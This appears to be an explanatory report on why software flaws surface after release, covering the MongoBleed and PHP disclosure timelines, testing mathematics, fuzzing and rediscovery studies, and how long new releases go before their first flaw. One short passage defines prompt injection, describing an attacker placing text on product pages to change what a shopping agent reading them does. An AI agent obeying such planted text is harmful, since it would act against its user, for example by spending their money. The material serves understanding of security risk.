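# Security vulnerabilities in new software and AI agents: why attackers find flaws after release, and how to launch with that in mind

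## Software flaws and how they come to light

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its owner has not allowed. Makers search for vulnerabilities before they release a product, but they miss some, and customers, professional researchers, thieves and intelligence services find them later. A researcher will usually tell the maker, who can then repair the product, while a thief will use the flaw and keep quiet about it.

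### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is an error that makes a program behave differently from how its makers intended. An online shop has a bug if its order page prints delivery dates in the wrong format, but this bug does little harm. Now suppose the shop sells gift vouchers, and it checks a voucher's balance when an order begins but reduces the balance only when the order completes. Two orders that arrive in the same second will both pass the check, so a £50 voucher will buy £100 of goods. This bug is also a vulnerability (or flaw), because it gives the customer something the owner never agreed to. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as a small script that sends the two orders close enough together. People often know of a vulnerability for some time before anyone has an exploit for it.

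CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a guide page from a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, defines the term more broadly, as any set of conditions that allows a breach of security policy. Its list of causes includes configuration and design decisions as well as defects. Even with faultless code, the voucher shop could be vulnerable because nobody changed the administrator's default password.

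The shop's attack surface is every point where an outsider can send it input, including the voucher box, the search box, the login page and the channel through which the courier firm reports deliveries. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also counts the points where an attacker can extract data. Each new feature tends to add a few more points.

A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Lidestri and Rowe, 2022) uses the term more broadly for any unpatched flaw, whether or not anyone has attacked it. The narrower sense is more useful for asking who finds flaws first, since it covers only cases in which attackers acted before a fix was available.

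### The life of one flaw

MongoDB is a database program, the kind of software companies use to store customer records. Its maker, also called MongoDB, runs it for paying customers in a hosted service called Atlas and publishes versions that people install on their own machines. In December 2025 the company disclosed a flaw that researchers nicknamed MongoBleed. Anyone who could connect to an affected server could read fragments of its memory, which might include passwords, without logging in. The server relied on the length the sender stated for a compressed message and never checked it against the length of the decompressed data, so a reply could include leftover memory.

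MongoBleed is unusually well documented, with dates for nearly every stage. Stanislav Kozlovski's 2 Minute Streaming post *MongoBleed explained simply* traces the flaw to the code change that introduced it and puts the first affected version at roughly 3.6. *MongoDB 3.6 Community Is Here!* (Murphy, 2017) gives that version's release date. MongoDB (2025) published a day-by-day log of its response, and CyberScoop's *MongoBleed defect swirls, stamping out hope of year-end respite* (2025) reported what happened afterwards.

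| Stage | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Written: the faulty change enters the code | 1 June 2017 | 2 Minute Streaming |
| Released, in version 3.6 | 5 December 2017 | Murphy |
| Discovered by the maker's security staff | 12 December 2025 | MongoDB |
| Patched on all of the maker's hosted servers | 18 December 2025 | MongoDB |
| Disclosed to the public | 19 December 2025 | MongoDB |
| Exploit code appears in public | 26 December 2025 | CyberScoop |
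| US government lists the flaw as exploited | 29 December 2025 | CyberScoop |
| Patch installed on users' own servers | far from complete on 29 December 2025 | CyberScoop |

Each gap in this sequence is a separate period of exposure, and the people at risk change from one to the next.

The defect entered the code six months before the finished version came out, and fixing it during that time would have taken almost no effort. According to Kozlovski, nobody reviewed the change that introduced it in the project's public code repository, though MongoDB may have reviewed it in private.

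For the next eight years and one week, anyone who noticed the flaw could attack any affected server that accepted outside connections. Neither MongoDB nor its users knew about the flaw. MongoDB said in December 2025 that it had no evidence of exploitation, while Kozlovski thinks the flaw was too simple to have gone unnoticed. Neither position has much support, because an attack of this type leaves no durable trace, as a researcher at the cloud security firm Wiz told CyberScoop. Evidence would probably be lacking whether or not anyone had exploited the flaw.

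The third gap, from discovery to patch, lasted six days for Atlas customers. During that time MongoDB knew about the flaw and its customers did not, so they depended on the company to work quickly and keep the flaw secret. This worked out well for Atlas customers because MongoDB runs their servers and patched all of them before it disclosed the flaw publicly.

Disclosure on 19 December increased the danger for everyone else, because attackers no longer had to find the flaw themselves. They could read about it, or compare the old code with the new to see what the patch changed. People who ran their own copies had to hear about the flaw and act on it, but MongoDB did not post on its community forum until four days after the formal notice. Exploit code was public within a week of disclosure, during the Christmas holidays. On 29 December the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the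 internet for exposed machines, counted nearly 79,000 MongoDB servers open to the public, of which almost 75,000 were possibly unpatched. It is unclear how many of those lost data. A vice president at the security firm VulnCheck told CyberScoop that details of real attacks had been "oddly lacking".

Some users never get a patch. InfoQ's *MongoBleed Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Read Data from MongoDB's Heap Memory* (2026) notes that MongoDB issued patched builds for versions 4.4 to 8.0 but will not patch versions 3.6, 4.0 and 4.2, which it no longer supports. Even when a patch exists, users are slow to install it. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports Microsoft figures that show a median patching time of about two weeks for Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers, and network appliances can go unpatched for over a year.

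The life of a flaw is distinct from the condition of any particular machine. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, called a system hardened when it has every security patch, vulnerable when it lacks at least one, and compromised once somebody has successfully exploited it. A typical system alternates between hardened and vulnerable throughout its life. Atlas was no longer exposed to MongoBleed on 18 December, when a small firm with its own server and nobody in the office until January was only beginning its exposure.

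MongoBleed's sequence of events is also less typical than it looks. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* tracked 473 flaws that attackers had used and found that only 16% followed the most common sequence, in which the patch came before publication and exploitation came last. Dates are often missing or imprecise. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% of the flaws and a patch for 15.7%, but could not date the first report to the maker for any of them. Most of their exploitation dates were the days when a catalogue listed the flaw, and attacks may have begun long before. The 29 December entry in the table above is also a catalogue listing date.

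### Who finds flaws, and whom they tell

Those who find software flaws fall roughly into three groups: the maker's own staff, outside researchers, and attackers, who may be criminal gangs or states. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) groups the first two as sanctioned researchers, since many outsiders work through bug bounties, in which a firm pays for reports of flaws in its products. MongoDB says its own staff found the MongoBleed flaw.

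Outside researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports it privately, the maker confirms it and prepares a patch, and the two publish together. This is meant to keep the flaw secret until users can protect themselves. CERT/CC divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Lidestri and Rowe studied operating-system flaws published between 2018 and 2021 and found patch dates for 8,860 of them. The median patch came out one day before disclosure, and only about 36% came out after it. They take this as a sign that researchers often tell makers first, which is plausible, but the pattern would be the same if makers had found the flaws themselves.

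Keeping a flaw secret takes pressure off the maker to fix it. Lidestri and Rowe cite an earlier study of 420 flaws in which makers took 28 days on average to patch after immediate disclosure and 65 days when disclosure was delayed. Those who favour immediate disclosure point to that difference. Their opponents answer that it leaves users exposed for those 28 days to any attacker who reads the disclosure.

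A case from October 2026 involving PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, shows many of the ways coordination can fail. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces one of two critical PHP flaws back to 2024, when the project had its first outside security audit in several years. At the time, nobody knew how to exploit the flaw. Each proposed fix risked breaking something else, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

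*PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), from the Japanese site @IT, gives the fullest chronology. According to @IT, researchers at the security firm Calif reported on 11 August 2026 that the same root cause allowed an attacker to run code on a server remotely, and OpenAI independently identified the cause the same day. The PHP project planned to publish its fix on 22 October. Details leaked around the 20th, so it moved the release forward to the 21st, but Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake and another company released repaired software early. Attackers could therefore study the fix before most users could install it.

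Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the two PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before disclosure, and that Amazon could not tell how the attacker had the details so soon. If an attempt on a decoy counts as exploitation, the pair was a zero-day. Installing the patch was then a problem on a very large scale, since Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) puts the share of PHP installations on unsupported versions at 73%.

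In a case like this, "discovered" can refer to more than one event. Somebody noticed a symptom in 2024, and somebody else recognized in 2026 what an attacker could do with it. The danger to users depended mostly on the second discovery.

### How flaws get their numbers

MongoBleed's formal name is CVE-2025-14847. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy dates to 1999, gives publicly known flaws an identifier made of a year and a serial number, so that a software maker, a researcher and a hospital's IT department know they mean the same flaw. According to NIST, a central team and a network of partner organisations assign the identifiers. The Record, a security news site, counted 470 contributors in 2025.

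The list is growing fast. The programme expected a little over 45,000 new entries for 2025. By 18 September 2026 the year's count had passed 67,000, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quoted a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count had reached six figures by 18 November. A CVE number records that somebody found a flaw and filed it, but doesn't imply that anyone has attacked it. A steep rise can therefore mean worse software, more software or more people looking. The US cybersecurity agency CISA names AI tools that speed up discovery as one source of the increase.

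### AI agents, and a common claim

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output causes actions such as running a command or making a payment. In a tool call, the model produces a request in a fixed format, such as "pay this shop £40", and the program around the model carries it out. If the voucher shop's customers send agents to buy for them, each agent's attack surface includes every product page it reads, because an attacker can place text there to change what the model does. This technique is called prompt injection.

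Agents that spend money are new, and a familiar warning comes with any new system: malicious actors will find its bugs after release. MongoBleed fits that only in part. The flaw did come to light after release, but it took eight years, and the people who reported finding it worked for the maker. The warning runs together three questions that can have quite different answers:

- Why do flaws survive the testing that makers do before release?
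- How soon after release does anyone find them? A product that is safe for its first month needs different precautions from one that attackers break on its first day.
- Who finds them first: the maker, a researcher who will report the flaw, or an attacker who will use it?

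## Why testing before release leaves flaws behind

A test runs a program on one input and checks the result, but most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. Testers can therefore only sample the inputs, and they find the flaws that their sample triggers. MongoBleed, for example, appeared only when a message stated a false length, so tests that used correct lengths would have missed it. The flaws left at release are mostly those that few inputs trigger, and fairly simple mathematics gives a rough idea of how much trouble they can still cause.

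### The arithmetic of testing

Give each flaw i a rate r_i, the chance per hour that testing will hit it. A flaw with a rate of one in a thousand takes a thousand hours to find on average. If hits come at random, flaw i survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−r_i t). Assume that the maker fixes each flaw as soon as a tester finds it. The rate at which the program still fails after t hours is then the sum, over all the original flaws, of each flaw's rate times its chance of still being there:

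E(t) = Σ r_i e^(−r_i t)

After t hours of testing, a flaw that causes failures at rate r contributes r e^(−rt) to the expected failure rate. A flaw with a high rate has almost certainly been removed by then, while one with a very low rate almost certainly remains but hardly ever causes a failure. The derivative of the contribution with respect to r is (1 − rt) e^(−rt), which is zero at r = 1/t, so the largest contribution comes from a flaw whose average time to find equals the testing done so far. That contribution is 1/(et), or about 0.37/t. After 1,000 hours of testing, no single flaw is expected to cause more than about one failure per 2,700 hours.

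A large program has flaws at every level of rarity, however. Suppose they lie evenly over the logarithm of r, so that there are as many flaws that take between 100 and 1,000 hours to find as flaws that take between 1,000 and 10,000. Write K for the number of flaws in each unit of the natural logarithm. The number with rates between r and r + dr is then (K/r) dr, and when the sum becomes an integral the two r's cancel:

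E(t) ≈ ∫ r · (K/r) · e^(−rt) dr = K/t

Each tenfold range of rarity holds K ln 10 flaws, or about 2.3K. With K = 100, testing goes like this:

| Hours of testing | Average time between failures | Flaws removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 hours | |
| 10,000 | 100 hours | 230 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 hours | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 hours | 230 |

Each row takes ten times as much testing as the one before it, removes the same number of flaws, and cuts failures to a tenth.

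Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, derived the K/t law more generally, using methods from statistical physics. They first showed that the failure rate can never exceed k/t, where k is smaller than the number of flaws at the start. They then argued that a large program stays close to this limit over a wide range of t, and that in this range testers will observe an even spread over the logarithm of r. The second result is an approximation and less firm than the first, but it agrees well with the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, which an engineer named Adams analysed in the 1980s. Adams's figures fit the even spread over several orders of magnitude, except for the most easily triggered bugs, whose numbers follow a steeper curve.

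Testers also try the inputs they expect customers to use, or whatever their equipment makes easy, rather than a random sample. Brady and colleagues proved what they call a version of Murphy's law, that testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with the program passing its tests. Flaws outside the tester's focus all remain. In their experience, a debugging team makes rapid progress at first and then slows down, but when somebody else gets the "tested" program, they quickly find several more important bugs. A low failure rate in the maker's laboratory is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate in a customer's office.

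Adams's records cover failures of all kinds, and security flaws might behave differently. The evidence is mixed. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) found that for the two programs with the longest records, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, vulnerability discoveries declined much more slowly than earlier work had found for bugs. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 379 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's browser suite, the Apache web server and the Tomcat application server. They found no sign that the rate of fixes was falling, apart from a drop at Mozilla that probably came from its developers moving to a different code repository. But Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, cite a study by Ozment and Schechter in which disclosures for the unchanged core of one BSD operating system, a free relative of Unix, declined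 over six years.

These results are compatible because Ozment and Schechter followed code that nobody had changed, while Mozilla, Apache and Tomcat kept adding new code with new flaws in it. The number of remaining flaws does seem to fall slowly in old code, but the only old code in a new product is what its developers reuse.

### One flaw against a million

The K/t law describes how often a program fails, but an attacker needs only one failure. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, illustrates this with an IRA man trying to break into a British Army computer and an army employee trying to find the flaws before he does. In the example, the program has a million flaws, and each takes a billion hours to find on average.

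Suppose a program has 1,000,000 flaws, and each takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours expects to find 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 flaw, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the maker tests for ten million hours, which is 5,000 people working for a year, its chance of finding any given flaw is 1 − e^(−0.01), or just under 1%. The maker therefore finds and fixes about 10,000 flaws, and the chance that these include the flaw the attacker would find is about 1%.

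The maker has done 10,000 times as much work as the attacker and has reduced the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find from 1 to 0.99. The maker would need about 690 million hours of testing to have an even chance of finding a particular flaw first.

Anderson later called this an extreme case, and it is, because it assumes a great many flaws that are all equally hard to find. With the same testing and attack hours, the maker does far better in the K/t model with K = 100. After ten million hours of testing, the failure rate is one in 100,000 hours, and an attacker with 1,000 hours has about a 1% chance of finding a flaw. But a thousand such attackers would find nine or ten flaws between them. Whether attackers have a large structural advantage therefore depends on how flaws vary in difficulty, but with enough attackers, some will get through even in the model that favours the maker.

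### Does it help to make flaws harder to find?

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that, under the standard assumptions of this kind of model, keeping the source code (the human-readable text of the program) secret makes no difference to these odds. A maker might hope that secrecy improves them, while open-source programmers tend to believe that publishing the code does, on the principle that "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow".

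Suppose that working without the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the maker's testers spent t hours with the code and the attackers don't have it, attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λt), so secrecy has cut the rate by a factor of λ. If the testers also worked without the code, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours with it, and someone with the code would find the remaining flaws λ times as often. Attackers without the code are λ times slower, so the two factors cancel and the rate is K/t, the same as if everyone had had the code from the start.

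A company's own testers have the source code, but Anderson argues that they do only a small part of the testing. Dozens of paid staff may work on a large product for months, and then tens of thousands of outside volunteers try a preliminary (beta) version without the code. Suppose fifty staff each test for 1,000 hours, or 50,000 hours in total, and 20,000 volunteers then each test for ten hours a week. If a volunteer needs five hours to match one hour of staff testing (λ = 5, the top of the range that Anderson quotes for mature systems), the volunteers overtake the staff in under two weeks. If λ is 100, they need about half a year.

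Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the assumptions: there are enough flaws to do statistics, the flaws are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and the maker fixes them as soon as anyone finds them. The theorem doesn't cover a small program with five flaws in it. For large programs, the other assumptions fail in ways that matter a good deal:

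- **Fixes are late.** According to Adams, IBM fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time somebody reported it. Anderson's own team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame.
- **Flaws are related.** The security processors that protect cash-machine PINs had been in use for some 20 years with hardly any outside attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
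- **Testers differ in hostility.** Evaluators whom the vendor pays are often much worse at finding flaws than the competitors and research students who attack a product once it is on sale.

Code quality can also differ, which would change K. When Anderson wrote, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so under the simple model it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He takes this to mean that Linux had better code, more effective testing or both, but he also notes that Windows may have attracted more hostile searchers.

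So the theorem is most useful for identifying which differences matter. For a maker, these are how quickly fixes arrive and how much hostile testing happens before release compared with after it.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

It is important to know how often a maker and an attacker find the same flaw. Rescorla argued that if they rarely do, publishing patches may do more harm than good. If flaws are plentiful and independent, removing one hardly slows attackers down, while the patch shows them how to attack everybody who hasn't installed it. His argument fails if an attacker would probably have found the same flaw anyway.

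The best experimental evidence about repeated searches comes from fuzzing, which means repeatedly running a program on automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, to see what breaks. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They simulated extra machines by rescaling the clock, so that a discovery made after an hour on one machine counted as made after half an hour on two. Real machines lose some time coordinating, so the paper's estimates of the computing power needed are lower bounds.

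Adding machines shortened the time needed to find the same flaws again. On a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 512 machines needed less than a minute to expose what one machine had exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional new flaw required multiplying the number of machines. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines working for 45 minutes reached no more of the code than eight did.

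This is another form of the K/t law. If flaws are spread evenly over the logarithm of their rates, each doubling of effort finds the same number of new ones, K ln 2. Böhme and Falk reproduced their results in a simulation with this spread, and they point out that the law fails if all flaws are equally hard to find. Their measurements are therefore evidence against the example of a million equal flaws, at least for this method of searching.

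They also give the maker a reason to fuzz before release, because an attacker who uses the same fuzzer for less time will mostly find flaws the maker has already fixed. In their hypothetical example, Google fuzzes its software for a month on 2.5 million machines, 100 times its usual number, and finds five new critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

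The protection weakens when the attacker searches in a different way. Several practitioners told Böhme and Falk that the way to find more bugs is to build a better fuzzer, since a tool that understands the program's input format can reach new code with a fraction of the computation. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery rate as a power law with an exponent α, where K/t corresponds to α = 1. For simple fuzzing, α was between 2 and 4, so a tenfold increase in time cuts the discovery rate to 1% or less of its earlier value. For participants in a bug bounty programme, who bring different ideas to the search, the combined α was about 0.4, so the same increase in time leaves the rate at 40%.

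Different searchers seem to find few of the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, draws on records of 207 exploits from a private group of exploit developers, covering 2002 to 2016. The median share of a stock of secret flaws that became public because someone else discovered them was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider found and disclosed the flaw it used.

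These figures come from one group's finds and count only rediscoveries that became public, so they would miss a flaw that two groups both kept secret. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

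The two studies probably differ largely because different people were searching. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different techniques, whereas people seeking rewards for flaws in the same browser are more likely to find the same ones. Even by the Android figure, nearly four in five flaws have only one known finder. The overlap between finders is enough to weaken Rescorla's case against patching, but a maker who keeps searching after release still can't expect to find the particular flaw an attacker holds.

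### Why the search grows after release

Makers stop testing for commercial reasons. Paid testers find fewer flaws as time goes on, so the cost of finding each one rises until it exceeds the damage the maker expects from leaving it in. Being first to market is often worth more than being careful, and Anderson and Moore describe "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational in many markets. Anderson also reports that as the shipping date approached, Microsoft let through more severe bugs if they turned up late and were hard to fix.

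Most customers never send a malformed message, so an hour of ordinary use is a poor security test. But software gets far more hours of use after release than during testing, and some of its users are hostile.

Customers also use the program under more varied conditions than testers do, on machines the maker never bought and alongside software the maker has never heard of. Ablon and Bogart describe a flaw in the 32-bit version of one system that nobody could exploit. The flaw became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out, and it lasted more than five years before it was patched. Testing the 32-bit version would not have revealed the danger.

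Once the program is released, anyone who can download it has a copy to study. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) notes that fuzzing is popular with researchers and adversaries after release because it requires only the ability to generate inputs. An attacker can make a million failed attempts on a private copy without the maker seeing any of them. If the software runs only on its owner's server, as the voucher shop's does, attackers have to send their attempts to that server, where the owner can at least record them.

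Finally, the prize grows. A search pays when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of the search. Take the attacker with 1,000 hours and a 63% chance of finding a flaw, and suppose that an hour costs £50 and that a working attack would bring in £5 per customer. The search costs £50,000, so it loses money when the product has 10,000 customers and makes money once there are more than about 16,000. The code is the same in both cases. A shopping agent that can pay from its user's account probably offers an attacker more than £5 per customer, which would bring the threshold down.

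C has to include the work of turning a flaw into an exploit. In the RAND data, this took a median of 22 days, and 71% of the exploits were ready within a month. Ablon and Bogart attribute only a small part of an exploit's price to labour and most of it to the value of the target and the shortage of supply. They give the example of the FBI, which reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into a single iPhone.

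V need not be money, and it can rise suddenly. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, leaving students in Germany with no legal way to watch it. They worked hard to break the encryption, so Sky gained a large group of skilled attackers even though its encryption system had not changed. Anything that lowers C, such as AI tools that make searching easier, has the same effect on the condition as a larger V. While a product has few users, the condition may not hold for anyone. This is one possible reason for a honeymoon period, the time between a product's release and the first public disclosure of an exploitable vulnerability in it.

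## How long new operating systems and databases go before they are attacked

The honeymoon period takes its name from *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, a 2010 study by Clark, Frei and colleagues. They collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular products, including Windows, Mac OS X, Red Hat Linux, the main web browsers and the PostgreSQL database. They matched these dates against more than 30,000 vulnerabilities that became public between January 1999 and January 2008, and counted a flaw only if somebody had demonstrated a practical exploit for it. The median release went 110 days before its first such disclosure. The shortest wait was one day and the longest was over three years.

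### The second flaw comes faster

Clark and colleagues found that the first flaw in most new releases took longer to find than the second, the reverse of what testing should produce, where each flaw takes longer to find than the one before. For each release, they divided the wait for the first flaw by the wait between the first and the second. This ratio was above 1 in 431 of the 700 releases (62%), with a median of 1.54. If a release with the median ratio and the median wait for a first flaw came out on 1 January, its first flaw would become public on 21 April and its second on 1 July.

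Suppose the first flaw turns up at a constant rate a and, once it is public, the second turns up at a constant rate b. The first wait is then longer than the second with probability b/(a + b), and the median ratio of the first wait to the second is b/a. If nothing changes after the first disclosure, a equals b, and by chance the first wait is longer in half of all releases. With a median ratio of 1.54, the formula gives 1.54/2.54, or 61%, close to the 62% in the data. Both figures therefore reflect the same finding, that the next flaw arrives about one and a half times as fast after the first disclosure.

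The effect is moderate, since nearly four releases in ten did not show it, and in some years about half did not. It was stronger for major releases, where the median ratio was 1.8. The exact overall median is not very reliable, because the paper also gives medians of 1.23 for open-source and 1.48 for closed-source releases, and an overall median would normally lie between them.

### Why attackers start slowly

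Clark and colleagues attribute the delay to learning. An attacker must work out how an unfamiliar system behaves and build tools to probe it, and some of that work also helps in finding the second flaw. They suggest that the second flaw may resemble the first, that the same tools may find both, or that the first disclosure may draw other attackers to a product that now looks weak. They did not test these explanations against each other, and the last one does not depend on learning.

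Windows Vista had 66 known vulnerabilities in its first year, against 119 for Windows XP over the same period, and Microsoft credited its new secure-development process. But XP had been on sale for years by then, and in its own first year it had only 28. Hackers knew XP far better by the time Vista came out, and more of them may have been looking for flaws in it, so either could explain its higher count.

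Although anyone could read their source code, open-source releases went a median of 115 days before the first vulnerability disclosure, compared with 98 days for closed-source releases.

The main evidence that attackers need time to learn a new system comes from reused code. Of the first flaws found in new versions, 77% also affected an earlier version, so the maker must have carried them over. These flaws can't have been very easy to find, because they had gone unnoticed throughout the life of at least one earlier version. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code. Clark and colleagues conclude that reuse shortens the wait because attackers already know part of the system.

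The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since old code may make up most of a new version. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper by Ozment and Schechter, measured this for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. It traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and found that 62% dated from before the first version studied. At least 61% of the lines in the last version were just as old, so old code supplied most of the flaws largely because there was so much of it. The difference in honeymoon ratios is harder to explain by the amount of old code, so it better supports the learning account.

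Reusing code can also remove the honeymoon entirely. In the data from Clark and colleagues, 21% of first flaws were already public when the new version came out. Including these flaws lowers the median wait from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio to 1.0, which means no honeymoon effect. For example, on the day Microsoft officially released Windows 7, it was vulnerable to several viruses that criminals had written for XP. So a maker can expect a quiet period only if it first fixes the known flaws in the code it reuses.

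### Disclosures are not attacks

The 110 days run from release to the first public disclosure. A flaw that an attacker finds and keeps secret doesn't appear in the data until somebody else publishes it, which took 6.9 years on average in the RAND records. Some of the 700 releases may therefore have been attacked well before their first disclosure. Others may have gone unattacked for some time after it, because many published flaws are never exploited.

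The sample consists of popular products, mostly from lists of bestsellers and frequent downloads, so it is weak evidence for obscure programs. It also ends in January 2008, before modern fuzzing tools and long before AI models that search for flaws.

More recent work tends to measure the later stages. *Longitudinal Vulnerability Lifecycle Analysis* (Albedah, Gashi and Howe, 2026) covers more than 278,000 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2025. Among the flaws with patches, 87% had one by the day of disclosure. Yet in direct races between exploit and patch, the exploit came first 75.8% of the time, and attackers' lead has grown since 2015. The average time from publication to attack also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported by CyberScoop (2026). None of these numbers measures the time from a product's release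 to its first flaw, so they can't confirm or replace the 110-day figure.

### New code every six weeks

If attackers have to learn a system, a maker might gain some protection by changing it often. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) tested this by comparing two editions of Firefox. In June 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of the browser every six weeks. For large organisations, it also kept an edition that received little except security fixes for a year at a time.

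Each fast release added about 290,000 lines of code on average and removed 160,000. The updates to the slow edition added about 4,700. Over the same period, the researchers counted 465 known flaws in the fast edition and 420 in the slow one, a much smaller gap than expected if new code were the main source of danger. All but 45 of the 465 affected both editions, so they were in the older code that the two shared.

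The result is good evidence that rapid releases didn't make Firefox much less secure, but it is less clear that they made it safer. Of the flaws that originated in the rapid releases, 41.5% became public while the version that introduced them was still current. The researchers stress that this is fewer than half, but it is a large share to find in six weeks. The share found in that time may be even higher, because Mozilla withholds the details of flaws it hasn't yet patched. Some flaws disclosed after their version was replaced may have been found before then.

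### Years in the code

The first flaw in a product may appear within months, but most of the others take years. Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, whose developers had extensively audited its security and fixed numerous flaws before the first version in the study. Half of the flaws that people later reported in that version's code still took at least 2.6 years to find. Reports slowed from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. One statistical model that fitted the data estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end, which would leave some 40 after seven and a half years.

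Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They agree that the system became more secure with age, but found that newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. The median lifetime of the 263 OpenBSD flaws they collected was 477 days. This is much shorter than 2.6 years, partly because their preferred method dates a flaw from the most recent change to the faulty lines, and partly because they included newer code, where no flaw could be very old yet. The median for Firefox was 308 days.

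*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these studies, covering 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects. It estimates when each flaw was introduced by taking a weighted average of the dates when programmers had last edited the lines changed by the patch and the lines nearby. The estimate for a single flaw can be wrong by years. In a test on 1,171 flaws with known origins, the errors mostly cancelled out, and the average lifetime was about 117 days too long. The paper therefore reports only averages over groups of at least 20 flaws.

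| Project | Average life of a flaw in the code |
|---|---|
| Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser | 758 days |
| Firefox | 1,339 days |
| Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | 1,733 days |
| PostgreSQL, a database | 2,337 days |
| PHP | 2,872 days |
| All flaws in the 11 projects | 1,501 days |

*2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from the code-hosting site GitHub, reached almost the same overall figure by a different method. It puts the typical wait before disclosure at 218 weeks, or a little over four years, and notes that its method probably errs on the long side.

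These averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. They also seem to be rising, by about 43 days a year across the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. The researchers think it more likely that developers keep adding flaws at least as fast as they remove them while the code as a whole gets older than that developers are clearing a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones. If developers were clearing a backlog, young flaws should make up a shrinking share of the total and the distribution of ages should change shape, but it hasn't. The researchers do see hints that the oldest code in some projects, such as Chromium, is becoming mature.

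Automated searching has not yet changed the pattern, at least for Linux. Fuzzers, which search for flaws automatically, came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. They are especially good at finding errors in how a program handles memory, yet the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux have followed the same trend as those of other flaws. In 2019, a fuzzer found two of the study's longest-lived flaws, which had been in Linux's USB drivers for about 13 years. A researcher had already used fuzzing to find a batch of flaws in the same part of Linux two years earlier.

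An average lifetime of four years per flaw is consistent with a wait of 110 days for the first one. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which an undiscovered flaw is equally likely to be found on any day, however old it is. If a product has N such flaws, each with an average lifetime of 1,501 days, the median wait for the first is 1,501 × ln 2 / N, or about 1,041/N days. With ten flaws, the median is about 104 days. This calculation ignores the learning curve and compares different products, but it shows that a product with ten exploitable flaws could be expected to go a few months before the first is found.

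### What a quiet first month is worth

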